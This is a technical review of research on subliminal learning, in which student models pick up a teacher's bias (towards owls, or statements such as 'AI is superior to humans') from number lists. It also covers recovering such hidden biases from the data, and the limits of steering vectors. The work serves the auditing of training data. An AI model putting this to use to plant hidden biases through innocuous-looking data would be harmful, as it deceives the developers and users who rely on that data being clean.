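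Nief and colleagues found evidence that the effect depends on context, which is harder to explain by the learning rate. They used rank-64 LoRA to fine-tune a student on number lists from a teacher biased towards owls, with Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student named owls in 21.4% of answers. The rate was 1.0% with an empty system prompt and 1.6% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Activating the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. A student can therefore seem free of a bias until the test includes words from its training prompts.

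Morgulis and Hewitt found that subliminal steering also works under full fine-tuning. Their result need not contradict the others, because they used steered teachers. Blank and colleagues got no transfer from prompted teachers when they fine-tuned all the weights of three models. With steered teachers, the traits did transfer under full fine-tuning, though less often than with LoRA. The simplest explanation is that steering leaves a stronger signal in the numbers, so some of it transfers even under full fine-tuning.

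### Does the effect depend on the optimiser?

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes every weight in direct proportion to its gradient, whereas Adam gives each weight its own step size. Blank and colleagues found that students acquired a preference for cats when trained with Adam but not with SGD, even after they adjusted the learning rate so that both methods reached a similar training loss. The students trained with SGD therefore hadn't simply learned less about the numbers.

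They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA parameters with very large gradients. Under SGD, these parameters dominate the update and obscure a weak but consistent signal from the teacher's bias. When they froze the 10% of parameters with the smallest Adam scaling factors, which correspond to the largest gradients, and gave the rest a common scale, SGD transferred the preference. Adaptive step sizes therefore aren't strictly necessary even in their own experiments, as long as something limits the largest updates.

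Nief and colleagues, by contrast, reported that ordinary SGD worked about as well as Adam with a prompted teacher. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt also got SGD to work, but with steered teachers and only after an extensive search for settings. For Qwen they needed a learning rate of 0.3, 1,500 times the rate they used for Adam.

The results on both questions are easier to compare side by side. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

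| Study | Teacher's bias | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Contrastive vector | Weaker transfer | – |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Likelihood-trained vector | Transfer | Transfer |

The type of teacher explains the disagreement about full fine-tuning but not the one about SGD, where two groups both used prompted teachers but got opposite results. Their usual training setups differed in several ways. For example, Blank and colleagues multiplied the LoRA update by four and trained for two epochs, while Nief and colleagues left the update unscaled and trained for three. It isn't clear whether any of these differences explains the opposite results.

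Hu, Koyejo and Potts provide further evidence that failures can come from the student's training rather than a lack of signal in the data. They tried adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt and fine-tuning only the embedding matrix. Each change strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had shown none under the standard method. They tested these changes on animal preferences from prompted teachers, so it remains unknown whether they would make a student state a whole sentence such as "AI is superior to humans".

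## Finding the bias inside the student and reading it back from the data

A student's answers show whether it acquired a bias, but not what changed inside the model. Morgulis and Hewitt looked for the teacher's steering vector in the student's activations, and then tried to recover it from the number lists alone, without training a student.

### The alignment score

To measure what fine-tuning changed, Morgulis and Hewitt compare the student's activations with those of the original model. Let d(ℓ) be the average difference at layer ℓ. The alignment score is

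s(ℓ) = cos(v, d(ℓ)),

where v is the teacher's steering vector. A score near 1 means that fine-tuning moved the student's activations, on average, in the direction in which the vector moved the teacher's. Averaging cancels much of what differs between prompts, so the score describes the constant part of the student's change and doesn't show how large that part is.

The steered teacher's own score is an upper bound in practice. It can be below 1 because the later layers' responses to the vector can turn the overall shift away from v. The teacher's activations don't change in layers below the steering window.

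Morgulis and Hewitt tested five steering windows in each of their four models, using three animals and three statements. The student's alignment peaked at the layers where the teacher had been steered, and the peak moved when they moved the window. A general fondness for owls would not explain this, since LoRA could have changed any layer and the number lists don't indicate which layers were steered. The peak probably follows the window because the same vector has different effects at different depths, so the student can match the teacher's numbers most closely by shifting its activations at the depth where the teacher was steered.

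They also trained students on numbers from teachers with the vector subtracted. Training on any number lists will shift a chat model's activations, and that shift might resemble v by chance. A chance resemblance would have the same sign whether the teacher's vector was added or subtracted, but a copied vector would change sign.

When the window covered nearly all layers, the peak score was consistently high on number prompts, questions about the bias and unrelated questions. It was also about as high for statements as for animals, even though the students were still unlikely to write the statements. A student's activations may therefore move in the right direction but not far enough to change its answers, which fits Morgulis and Hewitt's view that the bias is present internally but suppressed. Comparing how far the student's and teacher's activations shift along v would test this directly.

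### Do students of prompted teachers show the same shift?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* runs a separate test with contrastive vectors at a single layer. The researchers asked a model to talk about each of 55 animals and subtracted the average activations from the target animal's activations. They added the resulting vector after layer 14 of Gemma 2B Instruct or layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the model wrote number lists. They then measured the student's average shift on 512 number lists from an unbiased model.

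When the teacher was steered towards cats, the student's similarity to the cat vector peaked sharply at the steered layer. A student of a prompted teacher had no such peak at any layer, even though it preferred cats at least as strongly. The researchers also projected the students' average shifts onto the vocabulary. For students of steered teachers, the shifts favoured words such as "Cats" and "Eagles", while for students of prompted teachers they mostly favoured unrelated fragments.

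Blank and colleagues found a match between prompted teachers and their students. They derived a vector for each teacher and each student from number sequences. Because the vectors for all traits overlap, they subtracted the average across traits. Each teacher's vector then had high cosine similarity to its own student's, while the similarity between vectors for different traits was typically near zero. This comparison between traits controls for the possibility that the match comes from a direction every model trained on numbers would share.

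The two findings may be compatible. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares the prompted student with a vector from questions about animals, whereas Blank and colleagues compare it with the teacher's own activations on number sequences. A system prompt about cats may shift those activations in a direction that has little similarity to the cat vector, and the student may copy that direction. But this doesn't explain why the researchers also failed when they trained a new steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers.

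### Training a new vector on the numbers

Vector recovery uses the same kind of training that produced the teacher's vector, but with the number lists as the target text. Morgulis and Hewitt proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the original, unbiased model.
2. Create a new vector r, a steering strength, and two numbers that mark the first and last steered layers.
3. Run the model on 10,000 number prompts and the steered teacher's replies, adding r within the window.
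4. Adjust the vector, strength and window to make the replies more probable, and repeat for ten epochs.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between r and the teacher's vector v.

Only the last step uses the original vector. Someone with the number lists and the right base model could carry out the first four steps without access to the teacher.

The window needs special treatment because gradient descent can't adjust a hard boundary. Moving the boundary from layer 5.2 to layer 5.3 doesn't change which layers the vector is added to, so it doesn't change the loss. A soft window instead gives each layer a weight between 0 and 1, for example

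w(ℓ) = σ(k(ℓ − a)) × σ(k(b − ℓ)),

where a and b are the boundaries, σ is the same function as in BiPO's loss, and k sets how sharp the edges are. Morgulis and Hewitt raise the sharpness from 5 to 20 during training. The boundaries can therefore move freely at first and settle on definite layers later.

Training to recover the vector converged reliably with fp16 mixed precision but failed or stalled otherwise. The rest of the pipeline used bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values but rounds more coarsely. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, while the learning rate for the vector was 0.002, so rounding might erase small updates. To isolate the problem, Morgulis and Hewitt fixed the strength and window at their true values, stopped normalising the vector and switched from Adam to SGD. The similarity to the original vector then rose steadily as the loss fell, so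 the data evidently contained the direction even though training could fail to find it.

### How close the recovered vectors come

The table gives the cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors for five of the eight statements, averaged over four seeds. The last row is the average for the nine animals.

| Target | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
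| AI is superior to humans | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.546 | 0.691 |
| Never trust experts or authority figures | 0.771 | 0.632 | 0.491 | 0.327 |
| The government secretly controls everything | 0.629 | 0.813 | 0.482 | 0.369 |
| You should rob a store | 0.659 | 0.528 | 0.610 | 0.440 |
| Everything is hopeless and the world will end | 0.478 | 0.155 | 0.515 | 0.613 |
| Average of nine animals | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.523 | 0.678 |

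The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the recovered vector's squared length that lies along the original. For Qwen, this is 94% for "AI is superior to humans" but only 2% for the hopeless statement. The claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple has a similarity of 0.417, or 17%. Qwen's similarities for the animals vary much less, from 0.494 for tigers to 0.841 for penguins.

Morgulis and Hewitt say in one place that recovery is nearly as strong for multi-word biases as for animals, and in another that it is consistently weaker. All eight statements average 0.734 in DeepSeek and 0.627 in Qwen, slightly below the animals in both models. The five statements in the table average 0.529 in Llama, about the same as the animals, and 0.488 in Phi, far below them. "Nearly as strong" therefore fits DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but not Phi.

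The variation between statements matters more than the averages, and the wording alone doesn't explain it. The hopeless statement was recovered worst of the eight in Qwen but second best of the five in Phi. The Obama statement scored 0.823 in DeepSeek, about twice its score in Qwen. Each score is an average over four seeds, so a low score could come from one good run and several failures.

Biases that the students absorbed more strongly were generally easier to recover, but the relationship was loose. The correlation between recovery and the relative change in the target's per-token log-probability in the student was 0.46.

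### Why sampled numbers blur the vector

Recovery could be incomplete because the number lists contain too little information about the vector, or because the information is there but noisy. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, distinguished between these explanations using five animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They trained each new vector in two ways. One method used the numbers the teacher had written, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The other trained the vector to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token at every position.

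A few hundred number lists were enough to recover the original vector almost exactly from the full probability distributions, but recovery from the written numbers remained well below that level even with tens of thousands of lists. Most of the difficulty therefore came from seeing only a single sampled token instead of the probabilities it was drawn from.

Surprisingly, the first training step was almost identical in both cases, and in both it pointed well away from the original vector. Chen and colleagues explain this with the Fisher matrix F, which measures how much a small push in each direction changes the probabilities of the numbers. For short vectors, training moves r approximately along

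F(v − r) − noise,

where the noise comes from sampling and is absent with full distributions. In the first step r is zero, so training moves towards Fv instead of v. Directions that strongly affect the numbers dominate, whatever their share of the original vector.

An invented example has only two directions, and the original vector is (1, 1). A push in the first direction affects the numbers 100 times as strongly as a push in the second, so the corresponding entries of F are 1 and 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no noise, training proceeds like this:

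| Steps | First entry of r | Second entry of r | Cosine similarity to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

Recovering the weak direction requires long training, which also fits the sampling noise in that direction. If training runs to the end on N independent sampled tokens, the typical error along a direction with Fisher value λ is 1/√(Nλ). With 100 tokens, the error is 0.1 for the first entry but 1 for the second, as large as the value to be recovered. With 10,000 tokens, the errors are 0.01 and 0.1.

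The experiments followed this pattern. With 500 lists of written numbers, the error was lowest after 100 steps and had risen to 2.756 by step 1,000, on a scale where a vector of zeros scores 1. With 1,000 lists the error was lowest after 190 steps, and with 8,000 lists after 880. Sampling several replies to each of 500 prompts worked as well as using new prompts, as expected if the extra data mainly average out noise.

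This may explain Morgulis and Hewitt's partial recoveries, since they made ten passes over a fixed set of written numbers. A statement like the hopeless one could be hard to recover from Qwen because the statement's vector lies mostly in directions that barely affect three-digit numbers. But Chen and colleagues didn't test statements, and their setting was easier because they already knew which layers were steered. They also kept the vectors short so that the linear approximation would hold, whereas Morgulis and Hewitt steered as strongly as the number task allowed.

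The analysis also fits a result in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, where the average gradient on numbers generated by a steered teacher correlated detectably with the steering vector. The first gradient contains a distorted trace of the vector, and further training can partly undo the distortion.

### Putting the recovered vector into words

In practice, an investigator wouldn't have the original vector to compare with the recovered one, so they would need another way to work out what the recovered vector means. Morgulis and Hewitt use a step they call verbalisation. They add the recovered vector to the original model at a range of strengths and ask 19 neutral questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Where is that?". Because the questions are unrelated to the bias, any theme that recurs in the answers probably comes from the vector.

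GPT-4o reads the answers without being told the bias and guesses what the vector represents. A separate GPT-4o judge compares the guess with the true target and scores it from 0 (wrong) to 3 (accurate). A score above 2 generally means the guess identifies the bias.

At a strength of 7, one recovered vector made the frozen model write a complete target statement, "You should never trust experts or authority figures", followed by variations on it. The model was not a student, and the vector was trained only on number lists, separately from the one that had steered the teacher. This output is stronger evidence that numbers can carry a multi-word bias than the small probability changes in the students.

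High scores didn't require an exact match with the original vector. In Llama, the five statements in the table had similarities of 0.48 to 0.61, but their average scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.75. In DeepSeek, the "hopeless" statement had a similarity of 0.478 and scored 1.50. In Qwen, that statement and the Obama claim both scored below 2. The correlation between the judge's score and the bias's strength in the student was 0.63, somewhat stronger than for cosine similarity.

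Because the judge has the answer, it may accept vague guesses. For example, it might accept "pessimism" as the correct concept for the hopeless statement, even though that guess doesn't identify the claim that the world will end. A stricter test would give the judge all eight statements and ask which one the guess describes.

Verbalisation is also easiest when the bias is a fixed phrase, since a strongly steered model repeats it. In early experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt tried biases that made the model behave differently depending on the prompt. Neutral questions didn't reveal these biases because the behaviour appeared only when a prompt met the relevant condition, so an investigator might have to guess the condition first.

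Recovery also assumes that the teacher was biased by one fixed vector shared across a band of layers. The method failed in Morgulis and Hewitt's preliminary tests on prompted teachers, so failing to recover a bias is not evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Searching for a prompt instead of a vector

Hu, Koyejo and Potts approached the problem from the other side and searched for a system prompt that would explain the data. Their reasoning starts from the loss on a prompted teacher's replies. For any candidate prompt s, the expected loss is

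Loss(s) = H + KL(s* ‖ s),

where s* is the teacher's actual prompt, H is the unavoidable randomness of its replies, and KL measures how far the replies expected under s differ from those under s*. H doesn't depend on s, and the KL term is zero when s = s*. No other prompt can do better, so a perfect search over all prompts would find the teacher's.

There are far too many possible prompts for such a search, so the SALVE method (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) approximates it. It first trains 128 prompt vectors on the number lists, with the model frozen, and uses them in place of the system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds it one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations of each of four partial prompts and keeps the four that best predict a batch of 256 number lists.

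For prompted teachers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt that named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Of eight other methods, only LARGO ever named the animal, in 7 of 20 runs. LARGO also asks the model to put trained prompt vectors into words. Several of the others found gibberish prompts that predicted the numbers better than the default prompt did.

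SALVE could identify the animal even when a student trained on the same numbers had barely changed. When the researchers mixed unrelated numbers into the biased lists, SALVE kept working as long as the mixture still affected a student.

SALVE was much less reliable for steered teachers, which the researchers biased towards nine different animals. It sometimes named the animal, more often when the student's behaviour had changed strongly, but its prompts were far less fluent. In about a third of all runs, the search found a prompt naming the animal but discarded it for one that predicted the numbers better.

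Those rejections suggest that the problem lies in the approach more than in the search. When a vector biases the teacher, no system prompt produced the data, so there is no true prompt guaranteed to have the lowest loss. The prompt that best imitates the vector's effect on numbers may have nothing to do with owls. Hu, Koyejo and Potts suspect that a prompt is too limited to describe everything that training on the data would change.

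SALVE can recover more than a favourite animal when the bias comes from a prompt. In another test, the researchers used prompts describing sycophancy or malice to select 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a collection of 740,000. The selected answers had no obvious connection to the prompts. For most of the five models tested, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which another language model could predict the behaviour. One such prompt was an instruction to follow directions and ignore any doubts. The researchers did not test SALVE on teachers steered towards whole statements.

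## What one fixed vector can and cannot represent

Steering with a single vector assumes that adding the same direction to the activations on every input can cause the whole behaviour. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the vector's effect still depends on the existing activations and on the computation that follows. The model's own layers therefore have to produce any difference in the steered behaviour between two prompts.

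### A false claim with a condition

Suppose a researcher wants a model to name Barack Obama as chief executive when a question mentions Apple, and to answer normally about every other company. The vector is present in both cases, so it can't indicate whether the question mentions Apple. An attention head has to carry that information to the position where the answer starts. A nonlinear unit there then has to respond to the combination of that information and the vector.

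As an invented example, let m be 1 at that position if the question mentions Apple and 0 otherwise, and let s be the amount that the vector adds. Like the units in the earlier toy model, this one computes

max(0, s + m − 1),

and the layer adds six times the result to the log-odds of starting the answer with "Obama". Without steering, the log-odds are −3. The table gives the probability of that answer.

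| Amount added (s) | Question mentions Apple | Question mentions another company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |

The condition works at s = 1, but at s = 2 the vector alone activates the unit, so the model names Obama for every company. A researcher who tested only questions about Apple would see the bias get stronger and miss that it was no longer conditional. A vector added just before the output matrix would fail at every strength because it shifts the log-odds equally in both columns.

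The frozen model must also already contain a suitable unit. In the trigger experiment by Wang and colleagues, one constant vector made Gemma take risks only when a trigger was present, which shows that a model can contain such a unit. A rule that links one company to one false claim is more specific, though, and the nearest direction that training can find might affect the model's answers about all technology companies.

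One way round the problem is to let the addition depend on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* describes adapters that add

W₂φ(W₁h)

to the activation h, where W₁ and W₂ are small trained matrices and φ is a nonlinear function. W₁ could detect Apple in h, and W₂ could write the change only when it did. Input-dependent steering at the end of each block came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. This suggests that intervening on activations isn't itself a serious handicap, and that a fixed vector is limited mainly because it can't vary.

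### What a constant offset does to attention

Attention is one place where the model could apply a condition, since a head that looks for company names will find one only in some prompts. To decide how strongly position i attends to position j, a head computes a score hᵢᵀHhⱼ. Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two positions, and H is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention. With a vector v at every position, the score becomes

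(hᵢ + v)ᵀH(hⱼ + v) = hᵢᵀHhⱼ + vᵀHhⱼ + hᵢᵀHv + vᵀHv.

The last two terms are the same for every j, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax, so v changes the attention weights only through vᵀHhⱼ. This term adds an amount to position j's score that depends on what is at j, but not on which position is attending to it.

A vector can therefore make a head attend more to company names from every position in the text. Within that layer, it can't make the head attend from questions about executives to company names and from questions about headquarters to cities, unless the head already tends to do so. Fine-tuning can, because changing H adds a term hᵢᵀΔHhⱼ that depends on both positions together.

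Real models depart from this formula in two ways. They normalise activations before attention, so adding v also rescales the original activations. Qwen and Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes H depend on the distance between i and j. The last two terms then vary with distance and no longer cancel exactly.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a stricter limit for prefixes, which are trained vectors that occupy extra positions before the text in every layer. A prefix doesn't alter the scores among the real words. It only takes some attention for itself. If position i gives a one-vector prefix a share a, its attention to everything else shrinks by a factor of 1 − a, and the head's output changes from t to

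(1 − a)t + aWs,

where s is the prefix and W is the head's value matrix. If a is 0.3, a head that gave "Apple" 50% of its attention and "Obama" 20% now gives them 35% and 14%, so "Apple" still comes first. The prefix can only pull the output towards the fixed vector Ws.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) stresses that this limit holds only within one layer, because prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values of the layers above. Petrov and colleagues analysed this effect in two attention layers with nothing between them. The first layer's prefix changes the second layer's attention, and the total change can be large, but each new content-dependent term involves the content of only one position, like the vector's bonus above. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes altered attention patterns significantly and still performed badly, and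 concluded that the poor performance was not due to an inability to change attention.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on descending order, while a prefix reached 0%. When they pretrained a small transformer on four tasks, including both sorting orders, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

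In a deeper model with the same pretraining, a prefix could also combine two known tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each (93%), but it could not teach the model to replace each digit with how many times it occurred (1%). A LoRA update with as many trained parameters as a 12-vector prefix reached 92% on this counting task, while that prefix scored 0%, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the failure.

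The single-layer theorem doesn't apply to steering vectors, because a vector added before the attention step directly changes the queries and keys. The sorting result may not apply either, since a vector could give larger digits a bonus, though it isn't known whether that would be enough to reverse the order. Like a prefix, a vector adds no new trainable interaction between the contents of two positions.

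Prefixes generally select and combine a model's existing skills rather than create new ones, which also fits the view that steering vectors amplify existing computations. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) likewise derives limits on prompting that only changes to the weights can overcome.

These limits come from the frozen weights as much as from the vector. Petrov and colleagues also constructed a transformer in which a single input vector can specify any map from a user's token to a reply token, using one entry for each possible input. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later argued in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* that a prompted transformer can in principle approximate any function. A model with suitable weights could therefore follow thousands of conditions from one vector, but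 ordinary pretraining does not favour the development of such a lookup table.

### Removing the direction from a biased model

Blank and colleagues tested whether one direction can represent a bias in a real model, using both the teacher and the student in subliminal learning. They computed the teacher's vector as the average change that a trait prompt, such as one about loving cats, made to the original model's activations. The student's vector was the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's. Both are contrastive vectors, so the tests don't directly cover likelihood-trained ones.

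For the first test, they left the cat prompt in place but removed the component of the teacher's activations along the vector while it wrote number lists. For the student, setting the component to zero might have produced abnormal activations, so they reset it to its value in the original model. If u is the student's vector scaled to a length of 1, h the student's activation and h₀ the original model's, the reset replaces h with

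h − ((h − h₀) · u)u.

They also ran the reverse tests, adding each vector to the original model without a trait prompt. The table includes a second kind of teacher, which they fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers that showed a preference for cats.

| Test | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes numbers | Nearly all transfer disappears | No transfer |
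| Write the numbers with the original model plus the teacher's vector | Significant transfer | 50% of the preference |
| Reset the student's component along its vector | Over 50% of the trait disappears | Over 80% of the preference disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | Significant rise in the trait | 58% of the preference |

The percentages in the last column refer to a modest effect, since the fine-tuned teacher's student named cats in only 19.2% of its answers.

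When the teacher was prompted to have a trait, one direction accounted for nearly all of the signal in its numbers that passed the trait to the student, but it accounted for less of what the student learned. The rest of the student's change may lie in other directions or vary with the input.

Blank and colleagues also chose layers and strengths separately for each test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they added the teacher's vector from layer 23, but for the removal test they took the vector from layer 20 and removed it at every layer. The results therefore support a single direction at a suitable depth, but they don't show that one vector passes every test unchanged.

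The vector reproduced only part of the prompt's effect on the numbers. The cat prompt lowered the loss on the teacher's number lists by 0.141 per token. Adding the vector at a single token position instead lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much. Adding it at more positions might close some of the gap. But removing the direction stopped nearly all the transfer of the love of cats, so much of the prompt's effect on the numbers probably had nothing to do with that transfer.

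### Predicting which traits transfer

If students copy the teacher's vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can produce the trait. Blank and colleagues tested this for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared how often each animal's vector made the original model name that animal with how often a student named it after training on numbers from a teacher with the matching prompt. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Four vectors, for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, never made the model name the animal, and none of those preferences transferred.

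Peacocks were an exception, because their vector steered well but the student hadn't acquired the preference after two epochs of training. After ten epochs, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did, so steering had predicted the eventual preference but not how much training it would take. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

A student model can learn a steering vector even if the vector has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random directions and with randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder. In every case, the student's shift reached a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the teacher's vector within 1,000 training steps, but no meaningful trait appeared. A trait appears only if the model's later layers already turn the vector's direction into recognisable behaviour.

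Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector fully explains subliminal learning. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-4b-it than in Qwen, and Qwen's results became less clear when they extended training from two epochs to ten. They also have no principled explanation for why their student models needed adaptive step sizes.

A fixed offset failed in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In this network, a student can reach over 50% accuracy by imitating three of the teacher's outputs that have no connection to the digits. When Blank and colleagues trained only the bias terms, which amounts to learning constant offsets, the student's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

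The traits in these experiments were preferences, emotions and styles of speech. A single direction may represent a specific claim, such as "AI is superior to humans", less well.

### Many vectors with the same effect

When one direction is enough to cause a behaviour, others might cause it equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such alternatives always exist. They call a vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from scaled copies, gives the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength.

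Their proof makes three assumptions: the network is differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and changes at the steered layer can affect the output. It also treats the effect of steering as linear, which is reasonable for weak steering:

scores ≈ unsteered scores + αJv.

The matrix J records how fast each token's score changes with each entry of the activation. If some direction n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v and v + n produce the same scores. The same holds for v plus any multiple of n, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

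The argument's weak point is that the three assumptions don't guarantee that n exists. In Llama-3.1-8B, J has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, so all 4,096 directions could have an effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and n would need to have no effect for any prompt. It is more plausible that many directions have a weak effect than that some have none.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to estimate the number of inactive directions from activations on 200 prompts. Llama's activations varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 directions, depending on the layer. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions in any model. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between how much activations vary in a direction and how strongly later layers respond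 to it.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed a contrastive vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the first, and measured the change in a classifier's trait scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

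In another test, they compared each contrastive vector with the direction in which activations on the same prompts varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors produced trait scores that differed little (d no higher than about 0.25). The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so this comparison is informative only where both clearly steer the model.

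Some results fit the claim less well. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested prompts on new topics and in new genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt, which they had included for comparison. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores for these traits. But d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so greater variance should normally make it smaller.

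The token scores are a bigger problem because the perpendicular directions clearly affect the output. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved Qwen's scores by 85–105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54–84%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shift was 27–53% smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector of equal length. However, replacement removes one vector and adds another, so the total change is about √2 times as long as either one. If all the vectors affect the scores equally, as they roughly do in Qwen, we would expect a shift about 29% smaller even if the perpendicular directions were not special.

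The experiments show that vectors can differ in many ways without changing a trait score, though not that different vectors produce identical outputs. This makes a trained vector harder to interpret. Likelihood training measures only the probability of the target text, so two vectors could make "AI is superior to humans" equally probable and differ in all their other effects. Producing the sentence therefore doesn't establish that a vector is the model's representation of that belief. Removal tests provide better evidence because they show whether a biased model uses the direction.

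### Why separate training runs can still agree

Separate training runs sometimes find similar vectors, though we might expect them to differ if many vectors would work. For each sentence, the eight vectors that Subramani and colleagues trained from different random starts lay close together, and Blank and colleagues' student models shifted in their teachers' directions. However, Wang and colleagues' vectors for the same function had low cosine similarity.

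Separate training runs can end at similar vectors even when many other vectors would score equally well. In the linear approximation, the gradient with respect to v is a combination of the rows of J, so it has no component along any direction n with Jn = 0. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes v along n, and runs that start near zero stay near zero in those directions. Adam rescales each entry of the update separately, which can introduce components along n and make the runs agree less closely.

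An exact target sentence specifies which token the model should predict at each position, so training on one probably rules out far more vectors than training on a trait score does.

The stronger claim, that large parts of a vector have no effect on the output, does conflict with other evidence. Chen and colleagues recovered the vector almost exactly from full next-token probabilities, which would have been impossible if a large part of it had left those probabilities unchanged. Recovery from sampled numbers was much less accurate, so how precisely a researcher can infer a vector from behaviour depends on how much of the behaviour they can observe.

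## Reliability, range and damage to text quality

Most tests of how reliably steering works have used contrastive vectors, so their results apply only partly to likelihood-trained ones. Because likelihood-trained vectors are found by gradient descent, they may avoid failures caused by averaging activations over pairs of examples, but they will probably still have the failures caused by adding the same vector to every prompt.

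### Prompts that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over a whole dataset, but this one also measured each question separately. At each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, the researchers subtracted the score of the other answer from the score of the answer that shows the behaviour. A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to its seven results. A negative slope means adding the vector pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

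Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Questions about accepting correction clustered around a high value, while questions about preferring immediate rewards split into two groups. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled B, others when it was labelled A, and many when it was "Yes", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to compute the vectors. Such a bias can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. Suppose a vector raises the intended answer's score by 1 relative to the other answer, and also raises B's score by 1.5 relative to A's. The total change is +2.5 when the intended answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. The average over a balanced dataset is still +1, but on half of the questions the vector shifts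 the model away from the intended answer.

In some datasets, the labels explained much of the variation between questions. In others, most of it remained unexplained.

A vector trained to produce "AI is superior to humans" can't acquire a preference for the letter B from its target, which contains no answer letters. It could still depend on other incidental features of the training prompts, such as their length or how they begin. Unlike a contrastive average, likelihood training concentrates on the prompts where the vector works worst, just as it concentrates on the least probable words of a target. This should reduce variation in the vector's effect across the training prompts, but not necessarily across new ones.

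Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually still easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, though steering was weaker on average. The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models (0.769), so success depended more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

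### Geometry that predicts success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the model's activations. They computed vectors for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training examples for each, and tested each vector on 500 questions. At a strength of 1, steering shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

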